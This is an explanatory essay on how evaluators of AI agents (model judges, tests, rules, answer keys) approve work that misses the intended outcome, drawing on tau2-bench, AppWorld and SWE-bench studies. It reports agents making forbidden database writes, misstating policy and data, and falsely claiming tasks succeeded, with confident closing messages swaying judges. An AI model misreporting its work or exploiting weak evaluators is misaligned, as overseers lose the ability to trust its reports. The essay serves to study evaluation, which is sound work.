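# Judging success without ground truth: when an evaluator's approval and the intended outcome diverge

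## What does an approval tell us when there is no answer key?

Evaluating an AI system means deciding whether its work succeeded. This is easy for a school exam, because someone wrote down the right answers beforehand. Much of the work people now give AI systems, such as serving customers, changing software or summarising documents, has no answer key, so an evaluator has to judge it instead. The evaluator may be a human rater, a second language model, a set of automated tests or a written rule. It can check only the information available to it, so it may approve work that isn't what the person who set the task wanted.

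*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case in which a simulated customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The agent is a language model that can read and change the booking database through software tools. The airline's policy does not allow this cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it calls the cancellation tool, the database records the change, and the conversation ends politely. A model judge (a language model prompted to read the transcript and return pass or fail) passes the episode.

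The *intended outcome* is what the person who set the task wanted. Here, that means the customer is told "no" and the reservation still exists. The *evaluator* is the person or system that judges the work, in this case the model judge, and *approval* is its verdict that the work succeeded. The *proxy* is the property the evaluator checks in place of the intended outcome. Nobody wrote down this judge's proxy, but a fair guess is that it checked whether the conversation read like good service. The judge was given the log of tool calls, including the cancellation, but not the policy or a record of what the database should contain at the end.

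Im could tell that the approval was wrong because the episode came from tau2-bench, a benchmark whose makers had specified what the database should contain after a correct run of each task. This provides *ground truth*, a record, independent of the evaluator being judged, of whether the intended outcome occurred. A real airline running the same agent would usually have only the transcript and the judge's pass.

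### Why the answer key is missing

Evaluators sometimes have to judge work before its outcome is known. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that a finished chess game is easier to score than a single move, and a lot of agent work is like the single move. A change to a program may look sound until a rare input exposes a bug months later, but the team has to accept or reject the change before then.

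In other cases, someone could find the right answer, but nobody will spend the time or money to do it. Anyone can spot a gibberish book summary, but Huyen notes that you might need to read the book to check a coherent one. People often turn to AI because experts are too expensive, too slow or unavailable, and checking the result properly would require the same experts.

More time or money doesn't help where people disagree about what success is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that a software system has one ground truth, since one engineer's or user's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's. In Im's study, two annotators read the same airline and retail policies and labelled 120 episodes for whether the agent had complied. They agreed on 65%. They then met, decided that only the final state should count (so that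 a misstep the agent later corrected would not), and judged again independently. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.306 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both annotators had answered "compliant" so often that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 63% of the episodes. Their rule was also a choice, and a stricter reader could count corrected missteps against the agent without being mistaken, because that reader wants something different from the agent.

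### When approval is the goal

Suppose someone orders a birthday poem whose only purpose is to please them. If they like it, the poem has succeeded, so approval and success cannot diverge. The airline judge's approval, by contrast, is only evidence of success, because whether the reservation exists does not depend on the judge's verdict.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this distinction in 1961 with the example of a scorer in a game. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) applies the example to court judgments. No player can overturn the scorer's ruling, so in a sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule, so a ruling can be final and still mistaken. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply. The buyer of the poem is like the scorer in that game,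 while the airline judge is like an ordinary scorer, who can be wrong.

It helps to ask whether anything could show the verdict to be wrong. The answer can depend on the evaluator, even when the task is the same. If a model judge predicts whether the buyer will like the poem, its approval is evidence, and it can be wrong. The answer can also depend on what the person wanted. A user's high rating can settle whether they enjoyed talking to a chatbot, but not whether the drug dose they asked it for is safe.

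People can mistake a final approval for a correct one. The philosopher John Searle, whom *Final But Not Infallible* quotes on umpires, observed that some institutions give factual claims the force of declarations so that the argument can end and the next step can begin. Similarly, a closed support ticket counts as resolved in the company's records, and the next process starts from there, whether or not the problem was fixed.

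### The oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty long before language models. They call the mechanism that decides whether a run passed a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Howden later described an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, in a passage quoted by the testing blog DevelopSense. His description covers tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and even informal descriptions of a design.

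Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 are not, unless they also divide by 400. To test the function on 1900, the oracle has to know from somewhere that 1900 was not a leap year. For this function that is easy. For most programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, so testers fall back on partial checks:

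- An assertion states a condition that the output must meet, for example that any year reported as a leap year divides by 4.
- A metamorphic relation compares related runs, for example by running the function twice on the same year and requiring the same result.
- Differential testing runs two programs that ought to agree and treats a disagreement as a possible bug.

Suppose the programmer forgot the rule about centuries, so the function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year. Checks that work correctly can still pass this answer. The assertion holds because 1900 is divisible by 4, and both runs give the same answer. The two programs also agree if whoever wrote the second one forgot the same rule.

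Barr and colleagues formalise this by comparing an oracle, D, with a perfect oracle, G, which is the ground truth. D(a) means that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and G(a) means that the ground truth would accept it. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never accepts a wrong behaviour, and *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects a right one. Neither property is worth much alone, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. They write that, in general, no oracle has both properties, and that G is unknowable "in all but the most trivial cases". They allow one exception, on a view they call purely philosophical. If correctness simply is a subjective human assessment, then a human oracle can be correct.

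The usual names for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", can be confusing. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), a "false negative" is a failed test that the oracle reports as passed, but someone who thinks of the evaluator as detecting success would call it a false positive. The terms *false approval* and *false rejection* avoid this ambiguity.

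### What each evaluator can see

An evaluator's blind spots follow largely from what it has in front of it.

| Evaluator | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | The output or transcript, with whatever documents and time the rater has | Anything that takes longer to check than the rater has; systems the rater has no access to |
| Model judge | The text in its prompt, usually a transcript | Policies, files and database contents outside the prompt |
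| Test suite | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Other inputs; requirements for which nobody wrote a test |
| Rule | A few recorded facts, such as whether the agent changed the database when it should have changed nothing | Whether a permitted change was the right change |
| Comparison with a stored answer | The final state against one that someone wrote in advance | How the run got there; good solutions the author did not foresee |
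| Proof checker | Whether each step follows in a formal language | Whether the formal statement captures what its author meant |

The stored answer is the closest thing in the table to ground truth, but it can also be wrong. In a January 2026 engineering post on evaluating agents, Anthropic mentions a run that failed the evaluation as written even though the agent had found a better solution for the user. The post also distinguishes a run's outcome from its transcript, the complete record of messages and tool calls. Many model judges read only the transcript.

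Knowing what an evaluator reads does not tell us what its verdict rests on. Mughal and Bilal identify seven things one could cite to defend a pass or a fail: a specification, the existing code, a separate implementation, an earlier version, criteria that a person supplies, obvious signs such as a crash, and only what a model learned in training. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" means that a model gave the verdict, whichever of these the verdict rests on. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed use oracles that reach a verdict without a specification. They argue that what a verdict rests on limits how far it can be trusted, but they acknowledge that this claim is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates. The claim fits the airline case well, since the judge there had no policy document to cite when challenged on its pass.

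### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, and suppose, for once, that someone knows the truth about each.

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The *false approval rate* is the share of failures that the evaluator approves (12 of 60, or 20%). The *false rejection rate* is the share of successes that it rejects (2 of 40, or 5%). The *wrong share of approvals* is the share of approved runs that failed (12 of 50, or 24%). The observed pass rate is 50%, while the true success rate is 40%.

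Without ground truth, the team that runs the evaluator sees only the bottom row. Fifty approvals in 100 would look just the same if 50 runs had succeeded and the evaluator had made no mistakes. (If the team knows both error rates it can work back from the 50% to the 40%, under conditions that often fail.)

People confuse the false approval rate with the wrong share of approvals because the same 12 runs sit on top of both fractions, and "how often it wrongly approves" describes either. It doesn't help that here they come out close together, at 20% and 24%. They answer different questions, though. Someone who feeds the evaluator known failures and counts the approvals is measuring the false approval rate. Someone who holds an approved piece of work and wonders whether to rely on it needs the wrong share, and that depends on how common failure was to begin with. If *s* is the share of runs that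 succeed, *a* the false approval rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

wrong share of approvals = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − r)s].

With the same evaluator, the share of approvals that are wrong drops to about 2% for a better agent that succeeds in 90 runs of 100, but rises to about 65% for one that succeeds in only 10.

In the table, a run has a 40% chance of being a success before the verdict, 76% after an approval, and 4% after a rejection. An approval raises the chance because the evaluator approves 95% of successes but only 20% of failures. If the two rates were equal, an approval would carry no information about success.

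The airline judge comes close to that. Im reports a "false-pass rate" of 39.9% on whether the agent handled the task correctly, but this is a share of all episodes, a third quantity (12% in the table above). By the same estimate, the human annotators marked about 43% of episodes as failures. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a false approval rate of roughly 92%. The judge also approved about 97% of the successes, so an approval raised the chance that an episode had succeeded only from about 57% to about 58%. A reader who mistook 39.9% for the false approval rate would think this judge far more useful than it was. These estimates come from 120 labelled episodes with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, and the strongest model that Im tried did better.

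### Consistent and wrong

An evaluator is *reliable* to the extent that it gives the same verdict when it judges the same thing again, and *valid* to the extent that its verdict reflects the property people take it to measure. Reliability is easy to check by running the evaluator twice, which may be why people rely on it. If a judge passes a run and then fails the same run, one of the verdicts is wrong, but matching verdicts are much weaker evidence that the judge is right. Huyen cites an experiment in which adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency as a judge from 65% to 77.5%, though the experimenters cautioned that a judge may consistently make the same mistakes.

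Im's judge is a clear example of an evaluator that is consistent but not accurate. When asked twice about the same episode, it returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain most of this disagreement, because the annotators' labels for task correctness matched the benchmark's scoring on about 82% of episodes and the judge's verdicts on about 58%. An evaluator that approved every episode without reading it would have been perfectly consistent and would have matched the annotators' labels on about 57%.

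An evaluator's verdicts are valid only with respect to a particular property. The annotators labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. The judge's verdicts may fairly closely track how well the conversation read, which the annotators did not label and the airline did not ask about. If so, the judge is a decent measure of that property.

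## How can a check pass when the intended result is missing?

The model judge in the airline case approved a cancellation without having seen the policy that forbade it. False approvals can also have other causes. An evaluator may see that a run ended in the right state but not how it got there. It may rely on the agent's account of what happened. Or it may correctly apply a standard that differs from what the person who set the task wanted.

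### The deciding fact is out of view

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal and follow the user's request but break an organisation's policy. Suppose an employee tells an agent to send someone a folder of documents. Whether the policy allows this may depend on who the recipient is and where the documents came from. If these facts are missing from the conversation, neither the agent nor a judge reading it afterwards can take them into account. A more capable judge would not help much, because it would still lack those facts.

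Sometimes all the facts are on record, but no single check covers enough of them. Suppose a manager must approve any refund above $500, and an agent gives one customer three $200 refunds. A check that runs separately on each refund would pass all three. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) argues that companies have mostly settled on step-by-step checks like this one, and that a workflow can pass all of them and still break the policy, "with no component having failed".

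A designer can also hide the deciding fact by accident. In some of Im's experiments, a second language model, the verifier, had to check each change to the database before the agent could make it. To keep the verifier's prompt short, the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, a customer wanted to change an order that was still pending. The change was legitimate, but the order's status appeared at character 950. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the status, and the episode ended with the order unchanged. The model judge then read the transcript, found the conversation polite, and approved the episode.

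### Four evaluators on the same episodes

Im ran agents built on two models through 90 airline and retail tasks, with and without safeguards like the verifier, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators then scored every episode:

- Database scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- The model judge reads the transcript and the log of tool calls.
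- The policy-aware judge is the same model with the company's policy added to its prompt.
- The two-fact rule asks whether a correct run would change the database at all, and whether the agent changed it. It approves if the answers match, and it uses no language model.

The judge's verdicts were consistent but matched database scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge approved 929 of the 1,007 episodes that database scoring failed, and rejected 17 that database scoring passed.

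Disagreement alone doesn't show which side was right, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes by hand. In 11 of these, the agent had made a forbidden write, a change to the database that it should have refused to make. The judge approved all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The software shortened long transcripts, so the judge might have missed something, and Im ran it again on the full text. It still approved 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. Stronger models from the same company did better, but not in a way that makes them easy to use.

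| Evaluator (judges read full transcripts) | Forbidden writes approved, of 11 | Fully correct episodes rejected, of 55 | Agreement with human labels on task correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
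| Two-fact rule | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Database scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

Giving the judge the policy it had lacked made almost no difference for the two weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, caught all 11 forbidden writes once it had the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Rejecting every episode would also have caught all 11, so that count alone doesn't show that the model could tell good episodes from bad ones.

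The two-fact rule caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it could not have missed any. Im counted a write as forbidden if the annotators thought the agent's decision was wrong and the answer key contained no write for that task, and the rule rejects every write when the answer key contains none. A fairer test is the set of 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, including those where it failed to act or made the wrong change. The rule caught only 24 of these. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to change something but got the content or the timing wrong, which the rule doesn't check.

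GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53, more than the rule did, but it missed six forbidden writes that the rule would have stopped. An evaluator that rejected an episode whenever either of them did would therefore have caught at least 40, as many as database scoring did, while rejecting at most 13 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Im did not test this combination, and there are too few episodes to rely on the exact numbers. All the models also came from one company.

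The rule also requires someone to know in advance whether a write should happen. In tau2-bench the answer key supplies this, and Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request. That may be difficult, because requests of the same type can need different outcomes. The airline allows some cancellations and not others, depending on things like the fare, the insurance and the time since booking. To decide whether a particular cancellation should go through, someone has to apply the policy to the customer's booking, which is a large part of the job the airline gave the agent.

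This matters because forbidden writes can be common. Without safeguards, agents made them in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. Im thinks the difference may arise because many more of the airline tasks call for a refusal. The safeguards did not reduce forbidden writes by a statistically significant amount.

### The right result by the wrong route

Database scoring agreed with the annotators more often than any other evaluator in the table, but it mostly checks a run's end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the right end state but violates the rules on the way.

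In one benchmark case, a customer complains about a delayed flight and claims to be a gold member. The agent, which runs on GPT-5, looks up her account and finds that her membership is "regular". It then transfers her to a human colleague with a note that describes her as a gold member and asks for an exception. The run received full marks because the agent had looked up the account and had not changed the database, but the colleague who receives the note may well give her compensation she isn't entitled to.

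Cao and colleagues tested three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They gave GPT-5 each run along with the policy and had it check for six kinds of problem, any one of which disqualified the run. The share of reported successes that were corrupt by this standard ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. Removing the corrupt successes also changed the models' ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but its rate fell to 16%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell to 27%.

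Judges did badly in Im's study, so it's reasonable to doubt this one. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had flagged and confirmed 124. That is good evidence that most of the flags were right, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed in the runs it cleared.

Rabinovich and colleagues study a narrower failing that they call a *near miss*. *PolicyGuide* (2026) defines it as a database change, in a run that passed, made without a step that the policy requires first. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without checking whether the fare qualifies, and be right only because it happened to qualify. In Im's account, Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of state-changing calls in tau2-bench's airline tasks were hidden policy violations of this kind, even though the final state was correct. *PolicyGuide* reports higher rates for a standard agent, 25.4%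 on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks, counting changes that lacked at least one required lookup. These rates must depend a good deal on which lookups are counted as required, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports the highest rate. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on tau2-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule in the agent's instructions. The paper's tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract these rules and then check each run against them.

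### How much of this is harmless?

If the customer got what they were owed, it may not matter that the agent skipped a step. Whether this is a good objection to the studies above depends on which violations they counted.

This is a fairly good objection to the 83% figure. The violation AgentPex found most often was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the agent's instructions forbid. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, successful or not, and occurred in 128 of the 140 runs. The 12 runs without it must include the 10 perfect-score runs that had no violations. So, if the counts come from the same checks, at least 46 of the 48 perfect-score runs with violations broke this rule, and many of them may have done nothing worse. Sharma and colleagues also count as violations an agent's remark that an itinerary "now makes more sense"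 and sums the agent did without the calculator tool. In their worked example, AgentPex marks an agent down for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them, although that step came from a plan AgentPex itself had predicted.

But the same study found seven instances in which an agent running on o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. If the customer is genuine, the database ends up as it should, but the agent would have made the same changes for an impostor.

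The violations Cao and colleagues counted are generally more serious. Their tallies for the 131 airline runs total 178, since one run can contain several violations.

| Kind of violation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating the policy | 58 | Telling a customer that gold members get one free bag, when they get three or four |
| Acting or deciding against the policy | 50 | Offering a $100 certificate to someone who doesn't qualify |
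| Misreporting data | 37 | Giving a total of $282 when the records imply $542 |
| Words and actions that don't match | 22 | Never making a transfer that the customer had confirmed |
| Ignoring the customer's wishes or questions | 11 | Charging $209 after the customer had agreed to $69 |

More than half of these (95 of 178) are false statements about the policy or the data, and it seems odd to call them procedural. In one run, the agent rebooked a customer on the right flights but told him that one left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The booking was correct, but the customer would have planned his day around the wrong time. This error was part of the outcome, but the benchmark missed it because it checked the database, which doesn't record what the customer believes.

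Some of the 178 look harmless. One agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades, which matters only to a customer who wanted an upgrade. Others weren't really the agent's fault. In one run, the agent correctly refused a series of requests and offered a new booking instead, but the simulated customer accepted in the same message that ended the simulation, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The benchmark would have failed the agent for making it, because the answer key allowed no change to the database. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally disqualifying. The share of successes that an airline would want to undo is therefore probably lower than 27% to 78%, but it's hard to say by how much.

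In Im's study, annotators judged policy compliance by the final state alone. Some of the 40 "correct" episodes that the overly strict judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected may therefore have contained missteps that Cao and colleagues would have counted. If so, the judge was partly applying a different standard, and not all 40 rejections were errors. Im's results don't show whether this happened, because the annotators didn't record missteps separately.

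The objection is hardest to defend for near misses, which by definition do no harm to the database in the run where they occur. But people usually evaluate an agent to decide whether to trust it with other customers, and a correct end state in one run is poor evidence that the next will be correct. An agent that cancels bookings without checking the fare will eventually cancel one whose fare doesn't qualify.

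Not every bad step carries that implication. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls that could not validly run, such as those that referred to an outdated identifier. One agent design running on GPT-5.4 completed 94% of a sample of tasks from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. At least half of its successful runs therefore included an invalid call. When the software rejects a call and the agent recovers, the error may only waste some time, although that depends on what else the agent has started by then.

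### Taking the agent's word

The easiest way to check whether an agent succeeded is to let it report its own success. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. An evaluator that relied on these reports would approve every run those two designs finished.

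Agents with the other two designs did sometimes report failure. Of their 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit status, 1,425 had the status "success", so an evaluator that copied the status would have a false approval rate of 75.8%. In a typical case, the agent looked things up repeatedly, changed nothing, and declared the task complete. The rate excludes runs that stopped without writing a status, and the models behind these agents, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

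A model judge reads the agent's own report as part of the transcript, even though it is supposed to form its own view. Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight more recent models. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent's last message claimed that the job was done. For example, an agent might say that it had processed a refund when the database showed none. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

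These numbers need careful interpretation because Advani sorted the failures by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". That method can't distinguish an agent that claims a cancellation it never made from one that truthfully reports a cancellation the policy forbade, like the agent in Im's airline case. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time, which suggests that the labels usually reflect the wording of the messages, though not necessarily whether the agents' claims were true.

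Advani then asked five models to judge a sample of the runs, using several prompts, and scored them by AUROC. Here, that is the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false claim of success than to a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Missing information can't fully explain the low score, because that judge did no better (0.63) when Advani gave it the full task specification. The transcripts also contained usable clues, since a simple word-frequency classifier that Advani had trained on runs with known outcomes scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

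The agent's description of its own work seems to sway the judges. Advani compared false claims of success with honest failures, in which the agent admits that it couldn't do the job. Every judge rated the honest failures as much more likely to be failures, even though both groups had failed and a judge going by the outcome should score them about equally. In a small preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, which flipped roughly 20% to 25% of the judges' verdicts. The word-frequency classifier's verdicts flipped about as often.

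False claims appeared in 3% of failures on tau2-bench's telecom tasks, compared with 45% for airline and 47% for retail. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the phone independently, which may make it harder to claim falsely that it works. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and differs from the others in other ways.

### A correct check of the wrong thing

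A proof checker is about as strict as an evaluator can be, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result. But someone has to translate the theorem into the checker's formal language, and the checker can't compare the translation with what that person meant. If the translation is wrong, a proof can pass without proving the intended theorem.

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it like this: for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, such that q − p is at most 2. The author meant p and q to be different but forgot to say so. They can therefore be the same prime, with a difference of 0, and the statement follows at once from Euclid's proof that there is always a larger prime. The checker accepts the proof because the proof is correct, but anyone who read that the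 twin prime conjecture had passed formal verification would wrongly believe it had been proved. Rerunning the checker or using a second one wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone would have to read the statement and notice that it lacks the condition p < q.

The instructions for a model judge can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the judge must fail any answer that makes a false claim about a certain company, and an answer discusses a different company by mistake. The answer makes no claims about the intended company, so a judge that follows its instructions literally will approve it, even if it detects the mistake.

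*Veritas* (2026) describes how a model got the standard wrong while writing a verifier for one of tau2-bench's airline tasks. The model could see the task, the tools and the initial database, but not the airline's policy. It noticed that basic economy bookings in the database had no bags, and concluded that these passengers had no free baggage allowance. But the database recorded how many bags passengers had booked, not how many they were entitled to. The policy gives silver members one free bag. A verifier built on the model's rule would reject an agent that correctly booked the free bag, and might approve one that charged for it.

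People make these mistakes as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tau2-bench task in which a customer cancels two flights and asks for the total cost of the others, which were $402 and $306. The agent made all the right changes to the database and correctly answered $708, but the benchmark failed it because the answer key required the reply to contain "1628". An agent that made the same changes but gave the wrong total of $1,628 would have passed. People are more likely to notice an error like this when it fails correct work than when it passes a wrong answer, because a failure gives whoever did the work a reason to ask what went wrong.

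## Does code that passes its tests do what was wanted?

Like the airline benchmark's faulty answer key, a test suite can reject good work and approve bad work. Researchers have looked for both kinds of error in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that AI companies have widely used to compare their models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked how many passing solutions are good enough to use. OpenAI asked how often the tests reject working solutions.

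### From bug report to benchmark

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A user who finds a problem reports it by opening an *issue*. Someone then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* read the pull request, often ask for changes, and *merge* it once they're satisfied. SWE-bench uses issues that people had already fixed this way. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

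Two sets of tests then decide whether the patch passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The tests in one set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the other pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass both sets, and the agent can't see either of them.

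The person who wrote the human patch usually also wrote the tests that check the fix. They knew how the patch worked and wanted to check that one change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that such tests can be too strict for a benchmark, because they weren't written to define what every acceptable solution must do. The tests can also be too lenient. Their author had little reason to test for everything, since a maintainer would read the code before merging it, but SWE-bench uses the tests without that review.

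OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as a set called SWE-bench Verified.

### What maintainers thought of the patches that passed

METR first ran a small comparison (*Research Update*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. Four patches is a very small sample, and one reader objected in a LessWrong discussion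 (*METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation*) that this model was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR published a larger study, whose reviewers decide what gets merged in real projects. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues. The oldest of the five models used was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. It asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been set up to write proper ones.

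Reviewers disagree about code, so one maintainer's refusal doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To see how much this mattered, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR treats that 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

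On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. The other figures below follow from these two gaps and the 68%, under METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests.

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
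| Maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Wrong share of approvals | 61% | 42% |
| False approval rate | 45% | 36% |

The last two rows use "maintainers would merge it" as the intended outcome, which is debatable. By that standard, around half of the tests' approvals were wrong. The Decoder's news report *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* puts this finding in its title, but the title omits that the same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches.

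The adjusted column is the better one if maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad patches, the models' adjusted scores are too high. But the human patches were already part of the maintainers' own projects, and maintainers may have accepted some because they recognised them. The 68% would then be too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%, which alone would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

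### Was it only a matter of style?

Maintainers refused some patches because they didn't fix the issue, some because they fixed it but broke other code, and some because they worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two problems would bother a user who just wanted the bug fixed.

The problems maintainers found in passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that had not solved the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

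METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so it isn't demanding. The unadjusted pass rate on the tests was still 23.8 percentage points higher than the rate under this standard, so maintainers' fussiness over the last few details can't explain the whole gap.

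Wang, Pradel and Liu, in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), examined patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counted 7.8% of all the patches as correct even though they failed the developers' own test suite, which it evidently doesn't run in full. Differential testing also showed that 29.6% of the patches that had passed behave differently from the human patch on some input. Not all of these patches are wrong, since different behaviour can be harmless, and nearly half of the differences came from similar implementations that diverged somewhere. But the 7.8% is a fairly safe sign, independent of anyone's taste, that the tests miss real failures, and maintainers found more.

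### What METR's study leaves open

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality.

The maintainers also had no *continuous integration*, the automatic checks that usually run on every pull request, so they may have missed some breakages. The issues were old, and projects' standards may have changed since people first fixed the issues.

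The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems. Django alone accounts for 231, according to a breakdown on Simon Willison's blog, and METR had no Django maintainer. This could matter because the adjusted gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

METR found what it calls weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing, and that description seems right. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this could easily be chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the difference went the other way.

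The size of the gap matters for interpreting progress in AI. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. The problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so neither estimate is precise.

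### Correct patches that fail

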